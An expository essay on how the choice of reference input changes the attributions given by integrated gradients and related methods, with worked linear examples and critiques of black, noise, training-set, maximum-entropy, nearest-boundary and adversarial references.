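# Do reference inputs in attribution methods reveal a classifier's features or its adversarial sensitivity?

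## How an explanation depends on a reference input

An attribution method explains a single decision of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a number, its attribution, for how much that part contributed to the output. For an image, the result is usually a heat map, bright over the pixels that contributed and dark elsewhere. Engineers use these maps to debug models, and specialists may use them to decide whether to trust a model. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) applied their method to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and the map highlighted a few spots in the retinal image that seemed to be lesions.

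Many of these methods compare the input they explain with a reference input, which many papers call the baseline, and divide the difference between the two outputs among the parts of the explained input. Somebody has to choose the reference, and the heat map changes with that choice.

A classifier takes a list of numbers, x, and returns a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. With two classes, the prediction depends only on f(x), the score for class A minus the score for class B. The classifier predicts A when f(x) is positive and B when it is negative. The decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, is the set of inputs for which f(x) = 0.

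An input variable is one coordinate of the input, such as the brightness of one pixel. Much of the literature calls this a feature, but in the sense that matters for explanation, a feature is a property of inputs that carries information about the label in the data and that the model's output depends on. The roundness of a wheel, which involves many pixels, could be a feature. Sensitivity to perturbation requires only that the output changes when the input changes slightly, whether or not that change carries any information about the label, so a model can be highly sensitive to an input variable that isn't part of any feature.

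### Why the gradient is not enough

The gradient of f at an input gives, for each input variable, how fast the score changes when that variable moves a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. In a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights. The gradient was one of the earliest tools for explaining image classifiers, and it takes little computation.

An explanation by gradient alone can also be badly wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. This function rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the output is 1, and x must be responsible for the rise from 0 because it is the only variable. But the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so the explanation assigns no credit to x.

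This is saturation, and it also occurs in smooth functions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the function 1 − e^(−5x), which rises by 0.993 between 0 and 1 but has a gradient of only 0.034 at 1. Large networks behave similarly. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of Inception V4, an image classifier, as the picture fades in from a reference image. The score for the correct class rises quickly at first, then levels off and barely changes near the full picture.

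Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with this by adding up gradients along the whole straight line from the reference input x′ to the explained input x:

attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the reference to the input. The integral is the average gradient for variable i along that line, and the factor in front is the change in variable i from the reference to the input. For the saturated function with reference 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 1/2 and the change is 2, so x gets an attribution of 1, which equals the function's total increase from the reference to the input.

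Integrated gradients have a property called completeness, which means that the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the two outputs. To prove this, let g(α) be the score at a fraction α of the way along the line from x′ to x. Then f(x) − f(x′) = g(1) − g(0), which equals the integral of g′(α) from 0 to 1 by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The chain rule splits g′(α) into one term per input variable, the gradient for that variable times (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), and each term integrates to that variable's attribution. In practice, a sum over points on the line approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to approximate it within 5%, and they recommend checking the total of the attributions against the difference in outputs.

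Completeness holds for every reference input, so it does not show that an explanation is right or that one reference is better than another. In the saturated example, moving the reference from 0 to 0.5 reduces the attribution of x from 1 to 0.5. Moving it to 1.5 reduces the attribution to zero, the same value that made the gradient look wrong.

The other axioms behind the method do not determine which reference to use either. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line from the reference to the input is the only path that always gives equal credit to two variables that play the same role in the function and have equal values at both ends. This result determines the path only after a reference has been chosen.

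### What the comparison is with

Sarpong and Commey give a very small example in which changing the reference changes the attributions. Let f be the product x₁·x₂, and let the input be (1, 1), where the output is 1. With the reference (0, 0), each variable gets 1/2. With the reference (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second variable differs between reference and input. They regard both answers as valid, and they call this dependence on the reference "the correct behaviour" so long as researchers state which reference they used and do not present the result as the only possible one. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) also counts an explicit reference as a possible advantage, since it "states the question being asked", but says that choosing one is hard. For a weather model, the candidates include a climatological mean for the day, a reference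 forecast and another member of the same ensemble of forecasts.

This is surely correct as mathematics, but it is less satisfying to someone who asked only what the model bases its decision on, without any comparison in mind. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives a medical example. A model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and it rates a patient with a blood sugar of 0, which would be fatal, as high risk. With an all-zero reference, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for blood sugar, so blood sugar gets an attribution of exactly zero. This result can be defended as a comparison with another patient whose blood sugar is also 0, since blood sugar makes no difference between the two, but few doctors would have had that comparison in mind.

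The debate over better references uses three more terms. An adversarial example is an input that the model misclassifies even though it is very close to one the model classifies correctly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows some in which a person would not notice the change. A counterfactual is a closest input that the model classifies differently, whether rightly or wrongly. If a small edit to a scan changes the model's output from "diseased" to "healthy", and no smaller edit does, the edited scan is a counterfactual, even if the disease is still plainly visible. The data manifold is the region of input space in which realistic inputs lie. It is small, since most possible settings of an image's pixels look like static. If two variables always have the same value in real data, then (1, 1) can lie on the manifold but (1, 0) cannot,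 even though the model can be evaluated at both.

### One model, four references

A linear model makes the effect of the reference easy to isolate. The gradient is the same everywhere, so saturation cannot occur and the path does not matter. As Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, point out, the gradient part of the formula then characterizes the decision boundary regardless of the input. Integrated gradients reduce to

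attributionᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight of variable i. Only the reference x′ is left to choose.

For example, a linear model might have 401 input variables and no constant term, with a weight of 1 on the first variable and 0.1 on each of the other 400. In the input to be explained, the first variable is 2 and each of the others is 0.05. The score is 1 × 2 + 400 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 2 + 2 = 4, so the model puts the input in class A. How much of that score is due to the first variable?

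With the all-zero reference, a common default, the first variable gets 1 × 2 = 2. Each of the other 400 variables gets 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, for a total of 2. The first variable's share is therefore 50%.

Wang and colleagues propose a different reference, the nearest input that the model classifies differently. For a linear model there is an exact formula for the nearest point on the decision boundary, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, use as the building block of a method for finding adversarial examples. In ordinary Euclidean distance, the shortest way to the boundary is to change the input by −f(x)/‖w‖² times the weights, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 1 + 400 × 0.01 = 5, so the input changes by −0.8w. Each attribution is then the weight times 0.8 times the weight again, or 0.8·w². The first variable gets 0.8 and each of the others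 0.008, which comes to 3.2 for the 400 together. The first variable's share is now 20%. (A point exactly on the boundary is a tie. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues go 2% further in their experiments to get across it, which scales every attribution alike and leaves the shares as they are.)

Researchers studying adversarial examples often measure distance by the maximum norm, the largest change in any single variable. The smallest change that reaches the boundary then moves every variable by the same amount, each in the direction that lowers the score. That amount is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, 4/(1 + 40) = 4/41, or about 0.098. The first variable's attribution is 0.098, or 2.4% of the total. The others get 0.0098 each and 3.90 together.

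Finally, the reference can be a realistic input of class B, such as one with −3 in the first variable and −0.05 in each of the others. Its score is −3 − 2 = −5, so the difference to explain is now 9. The first variable gets 1 × 5 = 5, and the others get 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 each, or 4 together, so the first variable's share is 5/9, or 56%. To explain why a model classifies a microscope slide of tissue as tumorous, *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) uses image patches from slides without tumours as the reference. A generated image can also serve as the reference. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) describes a method that edits a medical image into a plausible one with a score near zero, and notes that such a reference can itself count as a counterfactual explanation.

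| Reference input | First variable at the reference | Each of the other 400 | Score at the reference | Attribution of the first | Attribution of the other 400 together | Share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Nearest boundary point, Euclidean distance | 1.2 | −0.03 | 0 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 20% |
| Nearest boundary point, maximum norm | 1.902 | −0.048 | 0 | 0.098 | 3.902 | 2.4% |
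| Realistic input of class B | −3 | −0.05 | −5 | 5 | 4 | 56% |

Completeness holds in every row because the attributions add up to the input's score minus the reference's score, which is 4, 4, 4 and 9.

The all-zero input also lies on this model's decision boundary, so three of the references have a score of exactly 0, and the attributions for each add up to the same total of 4. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a reference with a score near zero, so that one can read the attributions as a division of the output itself. All three references satisfy this advice, so it gives no reason to prefer 50%, 20% or 2.4%. Sundararajan and colleagues knew the advice was not sufficient, and they warn specifically against adversarially built references. The three references are also at fairly similar Euclidean distances from the input (2.24, 1.79 and 1.95).

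The two nearest-boundary rows differ because they measure distance differently. Euclidean distance is larger for one large change than for many small ones with the same total. The maximum norm favours spreading the change even more, because once one variable has moved by some amount, the rest can move as far without increasing the distance. Credit therefore shifts towards the 400. If distance is instead the total size of all the changes, the shortest way to the boundary is to change only the variable with the largest weight. The nearest boundary point then has −2 in the first variable and leaves the rest unchanged, so the first variable's share is 100%. The model, the input and the rule "take the nearest boundary point" are the same in all three cases.

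A variable's share from the nearest boundary point also depends on its units. Suppose we record the first variable in units a tenth the size, so that its value is 20 and its weight 0.1. The model's predictions stay the same, but under either distance the first variable is now indistinguishable from the other 400, and its share drops to 1/401, about a quarter of one percent. This matters little for pixels, which share a scale, but it is a problem for a table of ages and incomes. The share from the all-zero reference doesn't change with the units, although it would change if the zero point moved, as in a switch from Celsius to Kelvin.

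Another oddity of the nearest-boundary shares is that, in a linear model, they do not depend on the input. A different input, with 0 in the first variable and 0.1 in each of the others, also scores 4. The first variable now gets no share under the all-zero reference, but it still gets 20% when the reference is the nearest boundary point in Euclidean distance, as it would for any input off the boundary. Whether this is a defect depends on what the explanation is for. Wang and colleagues hold that the direction perpendicular to the boundary, which is the direction of the weights, is the only faithful explanation of a linear classifier's decisions. But someone who wants to know why this particular input scored 4 may find it strange that its values do not affect the shares.

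The result also depends on which realistic reference is used, because class B has many members. If the chosen member had −1 in the first variable rather than −3, the share would be 3/7, or 43%. Averaging over many references makes the result depend less on one odd input, and *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a new way to choose a reference, describes several methods that do this. In a linear model, though, the average of the attributions equals the attribution from the average reference, so somebody still has to decide which inputs to average. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* also asks whether using a distribution of references only postpones the problem.

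### How far the example carries over

Goodfellow and colleagues use the arithmetic behind the 2.4% to explain why linear models have adversarial examples. If every variable moves by ε in the worst direction, the score changes by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of variables. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of variables, even though no variable changes by more than ε. In the made-up example here, 400 changes of 0.098, each at weight 0.1, remove 3.90 of the 4 points.

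"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also reports a test on real images, using a linear model (logistic regression) that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The pattern of changes follows the signs of the model's weights, and the paper reports that a human observer would not readily recognize it as related to the difference between a 3 and a 7. An attribution that used one of these changed images as its reference would spread credit over that pattern.

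Deep networks differ from the linear example in two ways. First, the boundary is usually much closer than in the example, where the Euclidean step is 80% as long as the input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated the smallest change that flips the prediction of two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that it averaged 0.2% to 0.3% of the length of the image vector. Second, the gradient is not constant. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports significant non-linear behaviour even within a small perturbation of an input, and more of it towards an adversarial example than in a random direction. This contradicts the assumption of Goodfellow and colleagues that a network is roughly linear over such distances. Changing the reference in a deep network therefore alters both factors in the formula, the distance each variable travels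 and the average gradient along the way. The explanation still depends on the reference, possibly more than in the linear example, though the percentages from that example do not apply.

In the linear case, all 401 weights are visible, yet the first variable's share ranges from 2.4% to 56% depending on the reference. The same weights could occur whether the 400 small variables distinguish the two classes in real data or are noise that happens to move the score. Researchers have defended using a reference without signal, the nearest input that the model classifies differently, or a realistic input of another class, and each choice gives correct shares for some comparison. It has not been shown that any of these shares measures what the model uses.

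## The view that the reference should carry no signal

People usually hold a cause responsible for an outcome when they think the outcome would have been different without it. Sundararajan and colleagues base their use of a reference on this habit of comparison. If an attribution is meant to show what a pixel contributed, the natural comparison is with an input without that contribution.

Integrated gradients corresponds mathematically to a cost-sharing method from economics, which divides the cost of a joint project among participants according to their demands, starting from zero demand by everyone. As *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out, a participant in such a game can simply take part or be absent. A pixel always has some value, so somebody has to decide which value counts as missing.

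Sundararajan and colleagues want the reference to have a score near zero and also to convey "a complete absence of signal". This second condition matters because each attribution contains the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so shapes in the reference can enter the heat map along with shapes in the input. If the reference for a photograph of an elephant is a photograph of a microscope, the microscope's outline may appear in the explanation of "elephant". A reference of one flat colour has no outlines, so any outline in the map must come from the elephant photograph.

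Their warning against adversarial references has the same basis. They describe an image of a microscope with a tiny, carefully designed perturbation that gives it a zero score for "elephant". This image passes the near-zero test, but attributions computed against it may include artefacts of the perturbation. They argue this but do not test it. An unaltered picture of a microscope would presumably also score near zero for "elephant", so the near-zero test is weak even without an adversarial perturbation.

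For object recognition, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses a black image as the reference, a valid input in which people see no object. It notes that an image of pure noise would also qualify, but that black may give cleaner edges. For text, it replaces each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network, with zeros. No real text produces that input. The paper's justification is that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero is the limit of unimportance. The case for black therefore rests on what people see, and the case for zeros on what the network has learned.

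The zero reference has led to at least one discovery about a model. Sundararajan and colleagues used it with integrated gradients on a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein. Several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. The team inspected the architecture and found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so all atoms of the same type with the same number of bonds of each type contributed identically. This is good evidence for integrated gradients, because the inspection confirmed what the attributions suggested, but it is weaker evidence for zero in particular. Integrated gradients give equal credit to variables that play the same role, so any reference with equal values for those atoms would have revealed the same defect.

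### Black, blur and noise

A black reference is a problem when objects are black, because black pixels get no attribution whatever the model does with them, just as the blood sugar of 0 got none. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows a map that does not highlight the black parts of a killer whale. Any other flat colour has the same effect on pixels of that colour. One can defend this on the grounds that missing things should get no credit, but only by assuming that the model treats black as "missing".

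A black reference can still carry signal. The same article describes a set of handwritten digits altered so that the brightness of a patch in the top left corner encodes the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. A network trained on these images gets above 99% accuracy, and removing the patch from the test images confirms that the network relies heavily on it. The patch is black in every image of a 0, so a black reference would give the patch an attribution of exactly zero in those images.

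An all-zero reference isn't always black. In *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, Tan (2022) rescales handwritten digits to pixel values from −0.42 to 2.82, so an image of zeros is dark grey, 13% of the way from black to white. Tan also repeats an earlier test that adds a constant to every pixel and adjusts the network's first layer so that its outputs stay the same. This changes attributions from the all-zero reference but not those from a black reference, because the constant is added to black too.

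The maximum-distance reference avoids zero factors by making every pixel as different from the input as possible. It sets bright values to the minimum and dark values to the maximum. This produces a high-contrast negative that keeps the input's outlines, the kind of content a no-signal reference is supposed to lack.

A blurred reference fits the intuition that missing information means missing detail. But a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes under blurring, so its attribution tends to be small. The map therefore highlights edges and fine texture, and the middle of a large smooth object may have low attribution even if the model depends on it.

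Random noise has no outlines and no preferred colour, but some of its pixels will nearly match the input by chance. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a random reference value falls within 0.05 of a mid-grey input pixel one time in ten, and each near-match lowers that pixel's attribution for reasons unrelated to the model. Noise centred on the input image is another option, but the original picture remains visible in the reference unless the noise is strong.

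### Averaging over many references

Averaging over many random references removes most of the accidents of any single one. Expected gradients, a method that *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* credits to Erion and colleagues, builds this average into the definition:

attributionᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′))]

E is the average over references x′ drawn from a chosen distribution and over values of α drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In practice, each sample uses one random reference and one random point on the line from it to the input. The attributions sum to f(x) minus the average output over the references. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* finds that, with 500 samples, this sum converges more slowly than with a single fixed reference.

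A poor choice of reference distribution can remove the explanation altogether. For example, averaging over references drawn from noise centred on the input gives every variable in a linear model an attribution of zero, because the average reference is the input itself.

The training data are a better motivated choice of reference. Supervised learning already assumes that inputs come from some distribution, so it is reasonable to assume that an unknown pixel takes the values found in the data. This choice also deals with the black patch, because most training digits have a brighter corner than a 0 does. The corner therefore differs from most of the references, and the maps in the article highlight it.

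It is less clear that training images carry no signal when used as references, because each one shows something, usually an object of another class. "Absence" here means not knowing which image one has, and the attributions explain why the input's score differs from the average score over the training images. They therefore depend on the make-up of the data. If most of the training images showed dogs, an explanation of "elephant" would mostly explain why the picture is an elephant and not a dog. Averaging the images first and using the result as a single reference generally gives different attributions in a neural network.

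### Neutral for the model

Tan sorts the candidates by whom they are uninformative for. Black and noise are uninformative for people, and an average over the training set is uninformative with respect to the data. Neither need be neutral for the model, as with a classifier that separates black images from white ones. Tan proposes to measure neutrality by the entropy of the model's prediction,

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

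where p(c) is the predicted probability of class c. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and highest when all classes are equally probable. The maximum-entropy reference is the input with the highest entropy, found by gradient ascent. It doesn't depend on the input to be explained, so one reference serves for all of a model's predictions.

To test the idea, Tan made small data tables in which only some variables determined the label, trained a network to 100% accuracy on each, and tried references in which every variable had the same value. The correct attributions were known to give full credit to the relevant variables and none to the rest, and Tan's results came closest to this when the reference value was about where entropy peaked. Handwritten digits gave a similar result, but the standard for comparison was weaker because Tan had to build it by combining maps from several other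 explanation methods. In two further networks whose entropy peaked away from zero, the best reference value moved towards the peak but did not match it well.

These tests searched only among references with a single repeated value, which cannot contain an adversarial pattern. A search over all pixels could return an image that does. With 1,000 classes, requiring equal probabilities imposes 999 equations, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 variables. If any image satisfies the equations, there is generally a family of solutions with nearly 150,000 dimensions, and entropy alone is no basis for choosing among them.

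Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, consider a reference neutral if it lies on the decision boundary, where a two-class model gives each class a probability of one half. They also require the reference to lie within the distribution of the data and to be the boundary point nearest to the input. They want to avoid a line between reference and input that crosses the boundary several times, because the result would then mix gradients from unrelated parts of the boundary.

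Their search starts from a real input and moves it towards a randomly chosen example of the other class. The further the prediction is from one half, the larger the step. If the prediction flips, the next step goes towards an example of the original class, and so on until the classifier gives both classes equal probability. They tested the search on synthetic data only, including simulated brain images with 5,290 variables, of which 53 carried information about the class. On two-variable data, the search found the same boundary as an exact method.

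When the reference was the nearest boundary point, all the attributions were positive, which Morasso and colleagues count as a sign of reliability. But in a linear model this is guaranteed, because the attributions are proportional to the squared weights. Even a variable that is pure noise in the data gets a positive attribution if its weight isn't zero, so positive signs can't distinguish a feature from sensitivity to perturbation.

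*FRInGe* (Fisher–Rao Integrated Gradients) has the user specify a reference prediction rather than a reference image. By default, this prediction is uniform over all classes. The method then finds the shortest path from the current prediction p to the reference prediction q, using the distance 2 arccos(Σ √(p(c)q(c))). It changes the image step by step so that the model's predictions roughly follow this path, and it adds up the gradients along the way. The procedure determines the final image.

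The procedure often doesn't reach a neutral prediction. *FRInGe* reports the remaining gap from the uniform distribution for five networks. For ResNet-50, an image classifier, the gap averaged 2.4 even without the method's usual limit on step size, and that limit tends to widen the gap. Spreading the probability evenly over about 88 of the 1,000 classes would give the same gap. With the limit, the attributions for ResNet-50 missed the actual change in output by 42% on average, compared with about 1% for the smaller ResNet-18.

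### Whether an imperceptible change can reach a neutral output

A reference on the decision boundary can look exactly like the input. Suppose that an imperceptible perturbation flips a two-class model's prediction. As the perturbation grows from zero to full size, the probability of the original class changes continuously and passes through one half, so a smaller perturbation gives a perfectly neutral output. The distances that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured on photographs suggest how small that perturbation can be. A person would say that the resulting reference carries all of the signal.

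Requiring the nearest boundary point makes an adversarial reference more likely, because it favours the smallest change that reaches the boundary. Only the requirement that the reference lie within the data distribution is left to exclude such references, and a photograph with an invisible perturbation is extremely close to a real one. The search algorithm is safer than the definition, because each point it visits is a weighted average of real examples. For photographs, however, these averages look like double exposures, and they need not include the nearest boundary point. Morasso and colleagues suggest that their method could also be used for adversarial sampling.

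A uniform prediction over 1,000 classes is harder to reach than a tie between two, which has only a tenth of the entropy. The best evidence that an imperceptible change could reach it is a control experiment in *FRInGe*, which followed the plain gradient towards the uniform prediction without the procedure's usual constraints, on one image with ResNet-18. The entropy of the prediction changed substantially while the image stayed visually close to the original, and the resulting attributions were speckled. The paper does not report that this run reached the uniform prediction, so the experiment makes an imperceptible neutral reference plausible but does not demonstrate one.

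To counter this, *FRInGe* penalizes roughness in both the image and the changes made to it, citing adversarial examples as a reason. With both penalties, the changes in the same test image concentrated on parts of the object and the map became less speckled. With only the image penalty, the changes were again spatially concentrated, but normalized entropy rose by only about 0.01, so the prediction hardly became more neutral. The protection comes from an assumption about what images look like, which the user has to add because a neutral output doesn't supply it.

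The simplified version of the method controls only the probability of the predicted class, which it aims to reduce to 1 in 1,000. *FRInGe* notes that the remaining probability may then be concentrated on a few other classes. An image that the model confidently classifies as a microscope would meet this target for "elephant", which is close to the case that Sundararajan and colleagues warned about in 2017. Their requirement that the input itself look empty excludes such images, but it relies on human judgement about what is empty.

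### An objection to distant references

Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution*, object that a no-signal reference is often too far from the input. The straight line between the two passes through regions where the model behaves differently from how it behaves at the input, and the attributions include this foreign behaviour. Their example is a function of two variables made of two linear pieces:

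- F = x₁ + 4x₂ + 1 where both variables are at most 1
- F = 4x₁ + x₂ + 1 where both are above 1

F is 0 elsewhere, but the lines used here do not pass through those regions. The paper prints 2 as the constant in the upper piece and, with zero as the reference, gives attributions of (3.5, 6.5) at the input (1.5, 1.5) and (20, 19) at (4, 4). These attributions do not follow from the integral, because they add up to 10 and 39, while the printed function rises by only 8.5 and 21. A constant of 1 makes the pieces meet at (1, 1) and the correct values easy to compute.

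Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1.5, 1.5), the gradient is (1, 4) for the first two thirds and (4, 1) for the last third. The average gradient is (2, 3), and multiplying it by 1.5 gives attributions of (3, 4.5). Along the line from (0, 0) to (4, 4), the gradient is (1, 4) for the first quarter and (4, 1) for the rest. The average is (3.25, 1.75), and multiplying it by 4 gives attributions of (13, 7). The attributions total 7.5 and 20, which equal the rises in output, as completeness requires.

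The objection still holds after the correction. At both inputs the first variable has a weight of 4 and the second a weight of 1, yet the second variable gets more credit than the first at (1.5, 1.5) and less at (4, 4). The objection also doesn't depend on the function's jumps to 0, because the continuous function x₁ + 3·ReLU(x₁ − 1) + 4x₂ − 3·ReLU(x₂ − 1) + 1 agrees with both pieces and yields the same attributions.

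Still, (3, 4.5) correctly describes how the output rose from its value at zero. The second variable added 4 as it went from 0 to 1, and another 0.5 after that. The weights at the input instead describe how the output would respond to a further small change. Akhtar and Jalwana cite a proof by Srinivas and Fleuret that, for piecewise linear functions in general, no attribution map can both satisfy completeness and depend on the input only through the linear piece that contains it.

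Akhtar and Jalwana respond by moving the reference into the same piece as the input. With (3, 3) as the reference, the attributions are (−6, −1.5) at (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 1) at (4, 4). The ratio is 4 in both cases, which matches the weights. However, the ratio matches the weights only if both variables are equally far from their reference values, so Akhtar and Jalwana are wrong to state that it does so for any reference in the upper region. With (3.5, 2) as the reference, for example, the attributions at (4, 4) are 4 × 0.5 = 2 and 1 × 2 = 2, a ratio of 1.

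For real networks, Akhtar and Jalwana ask for a reference with nearly the same output as the input, in which every pixel differs from the input by at least a set amount. The minimum difference prevents the zero factors that make a black reference ignore black pixels. The similar output is meant to encourage the network to use similar weights for both images. But by completeness the attributions then sum to about zero, so they can't be read as a division of the score. A reference on the same flat stretch of the function as the input also meets both conditions and gives no pixel any credit, so the saturation problem returns. Akhtar and Jalwana present this reference as a computational form of absence, but if it has the same elephant score as the input, then judged by that score the elephant is equally present in both images.

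### Different references for different questions

Work from 2026 suggests resolving the dispute by matching the reference to the question being asked, rather than looking for one correct reference. Sarpong and Commey make this argument with their product example, and *FRInGe* treats the reference prediction as an explicit design choice. The uniform prediction is its default, but a user could choose a prediction that favours a particular alternative class, or an even tie between two classes. On this view, (3, 4.5) is right for someone who asks how the output rose from its value at zero, and (−6, −1.5) is right for someone who asks how (1.5, 1.5) differs from (3, 3). A black image, a training set and a boundary point likewise suit three different questions.

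This view explains why decades-old mathematics hasn't settled the matter, and it also leaves no grounds for excluding adversarial references. If each reference defines a different question, then the attributions from the doctored microscope image contain no artefacts. They correctly divide the difference in elephant score between the elephant photograph and that image, and the only remaining objection is that few people wanted to know about that difference.

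## The view that the reference should be the nearest input classified differently

Classification is a choice between classes, so someone who asks why a model labelled a picture "elephant" may want to know what kept the picture out of the other classes, rather than how its elephant score compares with that of a black image. On this view, the reference should be the closest input that the model puts in another class, because the difference between the two inputs keeps the original on its side of the decision boundary.

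Chapman-Rounds, Pazos and colleagues (2019), in *EMAP*, argue that the reference should be the nearest input classified differently. An input's class depends on where it lies relative to the decision boundary, and the smallest change that flips the class points to the nearest part of that boundary. So a variable that accounts for much of this change must, they argue, have contributed much to the original classification. They add that people often ask for an explanation because they suspect a mistake, and this change shows them what would have to be different for the model to give another answer.

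This reference also seems to need no human judgement. In *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*, Pan, Li and Zhu (2021) ask why anyone should prefer a black image to white noise if neither carries any signal. By contrast, an adversarial example aimed at a particular class is defined using only the model and the input, as the closest altered input that the model assigns to that class.

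The nearest-boundary reference also avoids two problems with a black reference image. Black pixels in the input no longer automatically get zero attribution, because they can differ from the reference. The line between the reference and the input is short, which answers Akhtar and Jalwana's objection to distant references. Wang and colleagues count this as an advantage of their method.

Sundararajan and colleagues warned that an adversarial reference would introduce artefacts into the attributions. A defender of the nearest-input view can reply that if an imperceptible pattern determines the model's output, a faithful explanation should show that pattern, however odd it looks, and the fault would lie with the model.

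The argument in *EMAP* has a gap, though, because the smallest flip shows how steeply the score responds to a change in each variable, which need not match what that variable contributes to the current score. In the linear example with 401 variables, the first variable changes the most in the smallest flip even for an input in which it is 0 and adds nothing to the score.

Experiments by Chapman-Rounds and colleagues fit this reading. They trained one neural network to imitate a random forest, a classifier without useful gradients, and a second to produce small perturbations that flip the first network's prediction. On synthetic data with two variables, the perturbations were nearly identical to the output of LIME, which fits a linear model to a classifier's outputs around one input. This is good evidence that the smallest perturbation that flips a prediction recovers the classifier's local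 slope, but it doesn't show whether that slope reflects a feature.

### Adversarial Gradient Integration

Pan and colleagues turn the idea into an algorithm for image classifiers, Adversarial Gradient Integration. It works on the predicted probabilities, and for ImageNet it goes as follows:

1. Pick a random false class, meaning any class other than the one to be explained (the true class).
2. Compute the gradient of the false class's probability, and move every pixel by 0.05 in whichever direction raises that probability. Only the sign of the gradient counts, so all pixels move equally far.
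3. Multiply each pixel's change by the gradient of the true class's probability before the step, and subtract the product from the pixel's running total. A pixel gains credit if its change lowers the probability of the true class.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model predicts the false class, or for at most 20 steps.
5. Return to the original image and do the same for another false class. After 20 false classes, add up the totals.

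In symbols, with t for the true class, i for the false class and j for the pixel, each step adds

−(∂pₜ/∂xⱼ) × 0.05 × sign(∂pᵢ/∂xⱼ)

to the attribution of pixel j.

Suppose that in the 401-variable model the probability of class A is 1/(1 + e^(−f)), so the score of 4 gives a probability of 98%, and that class B is the only false class. Each step lowers every variable by 0.05, which lowers the score by 0.05 × 41 = 2.05. The score falls from 4 to 1.95 and then to −0.1, where the model predicts B and the algorithm stops. The algorithm credits each variable in proportion to its weight, so the first variable's share is 1/41, or 2.4%. Its share is the same when the reference is the nearest boundary point in the maximum norm.

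The formula in the paper's derivation uses the normalized gradient rather than its sign, and would give 20% in this example. Pan and colleagues switched to signs because a signed search gets stuck less often, but the switch also changes the first variable's share by a factor of eight.

Pan and colleagues also state that their method satisfies completeness because it integrates gradients along a path. This holds in the limit of very small steps. In the example, the attributions add up to 0.26 while the probability of class A falls by 0.51, because the gradient grows on the way to the boundary and each step uses the gradient at its starting point. Smaller steps would close the gap but require more computation.

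Pan and colleagues justify the curved path using the network's second-to-last layer. Class scores are weighted sums of that layer's activations, so the direction of steepest ascent is the same everywhere in the space of those activations, and the steepest path is a straight line. They regard this line as the natural route between two classes and claim that following the gradient in pixel space traces it.

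Let w be the weights of a class and J the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the pixels. The gradient in pixel space is Jᵀw, so a small step along it moves the activations in the direction JJᵀw, which usually differs from w. Taking the signs of the gradient changes the direction again. The curved path may still be a good one, but this argument doesn't show that it is.

### From the false classes to the true class

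Each run of the algorithm explains why the model predicts the true class rather than one particular false class. Pan and colleagues give the example of an image of a koala in a tree. The map highlights only the koala when the false class is toilet tissue. It also highlights part of the tree trunk when the false class is polecat, perhaps because koalas live in trees and polecats don't. Both maps are sensible, and the difference between them shows how much the map depends on the false class.

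To explain "koala" as such, Pan and colleagues add up the maps. They start from the fact that the probabilities of all classes sum to 1. If the pixels change slightly, whatever the true class loses the false classes gain, so the gradients of all the probabilities sum to zero:

∇pₜ(x) = −Σ ∇pᵢ(x), summed over the false classes i

From this they infer that discriminating the input from every false class amounts to classifying it as the true class, so the sum of the maps should be equivalent to an explanation of the true class. They are right to call this an assumption, because the identity relates gradients at a single point. The runs for different false classes move away from the input in different directions, so from the second step on they use gradients at different points.

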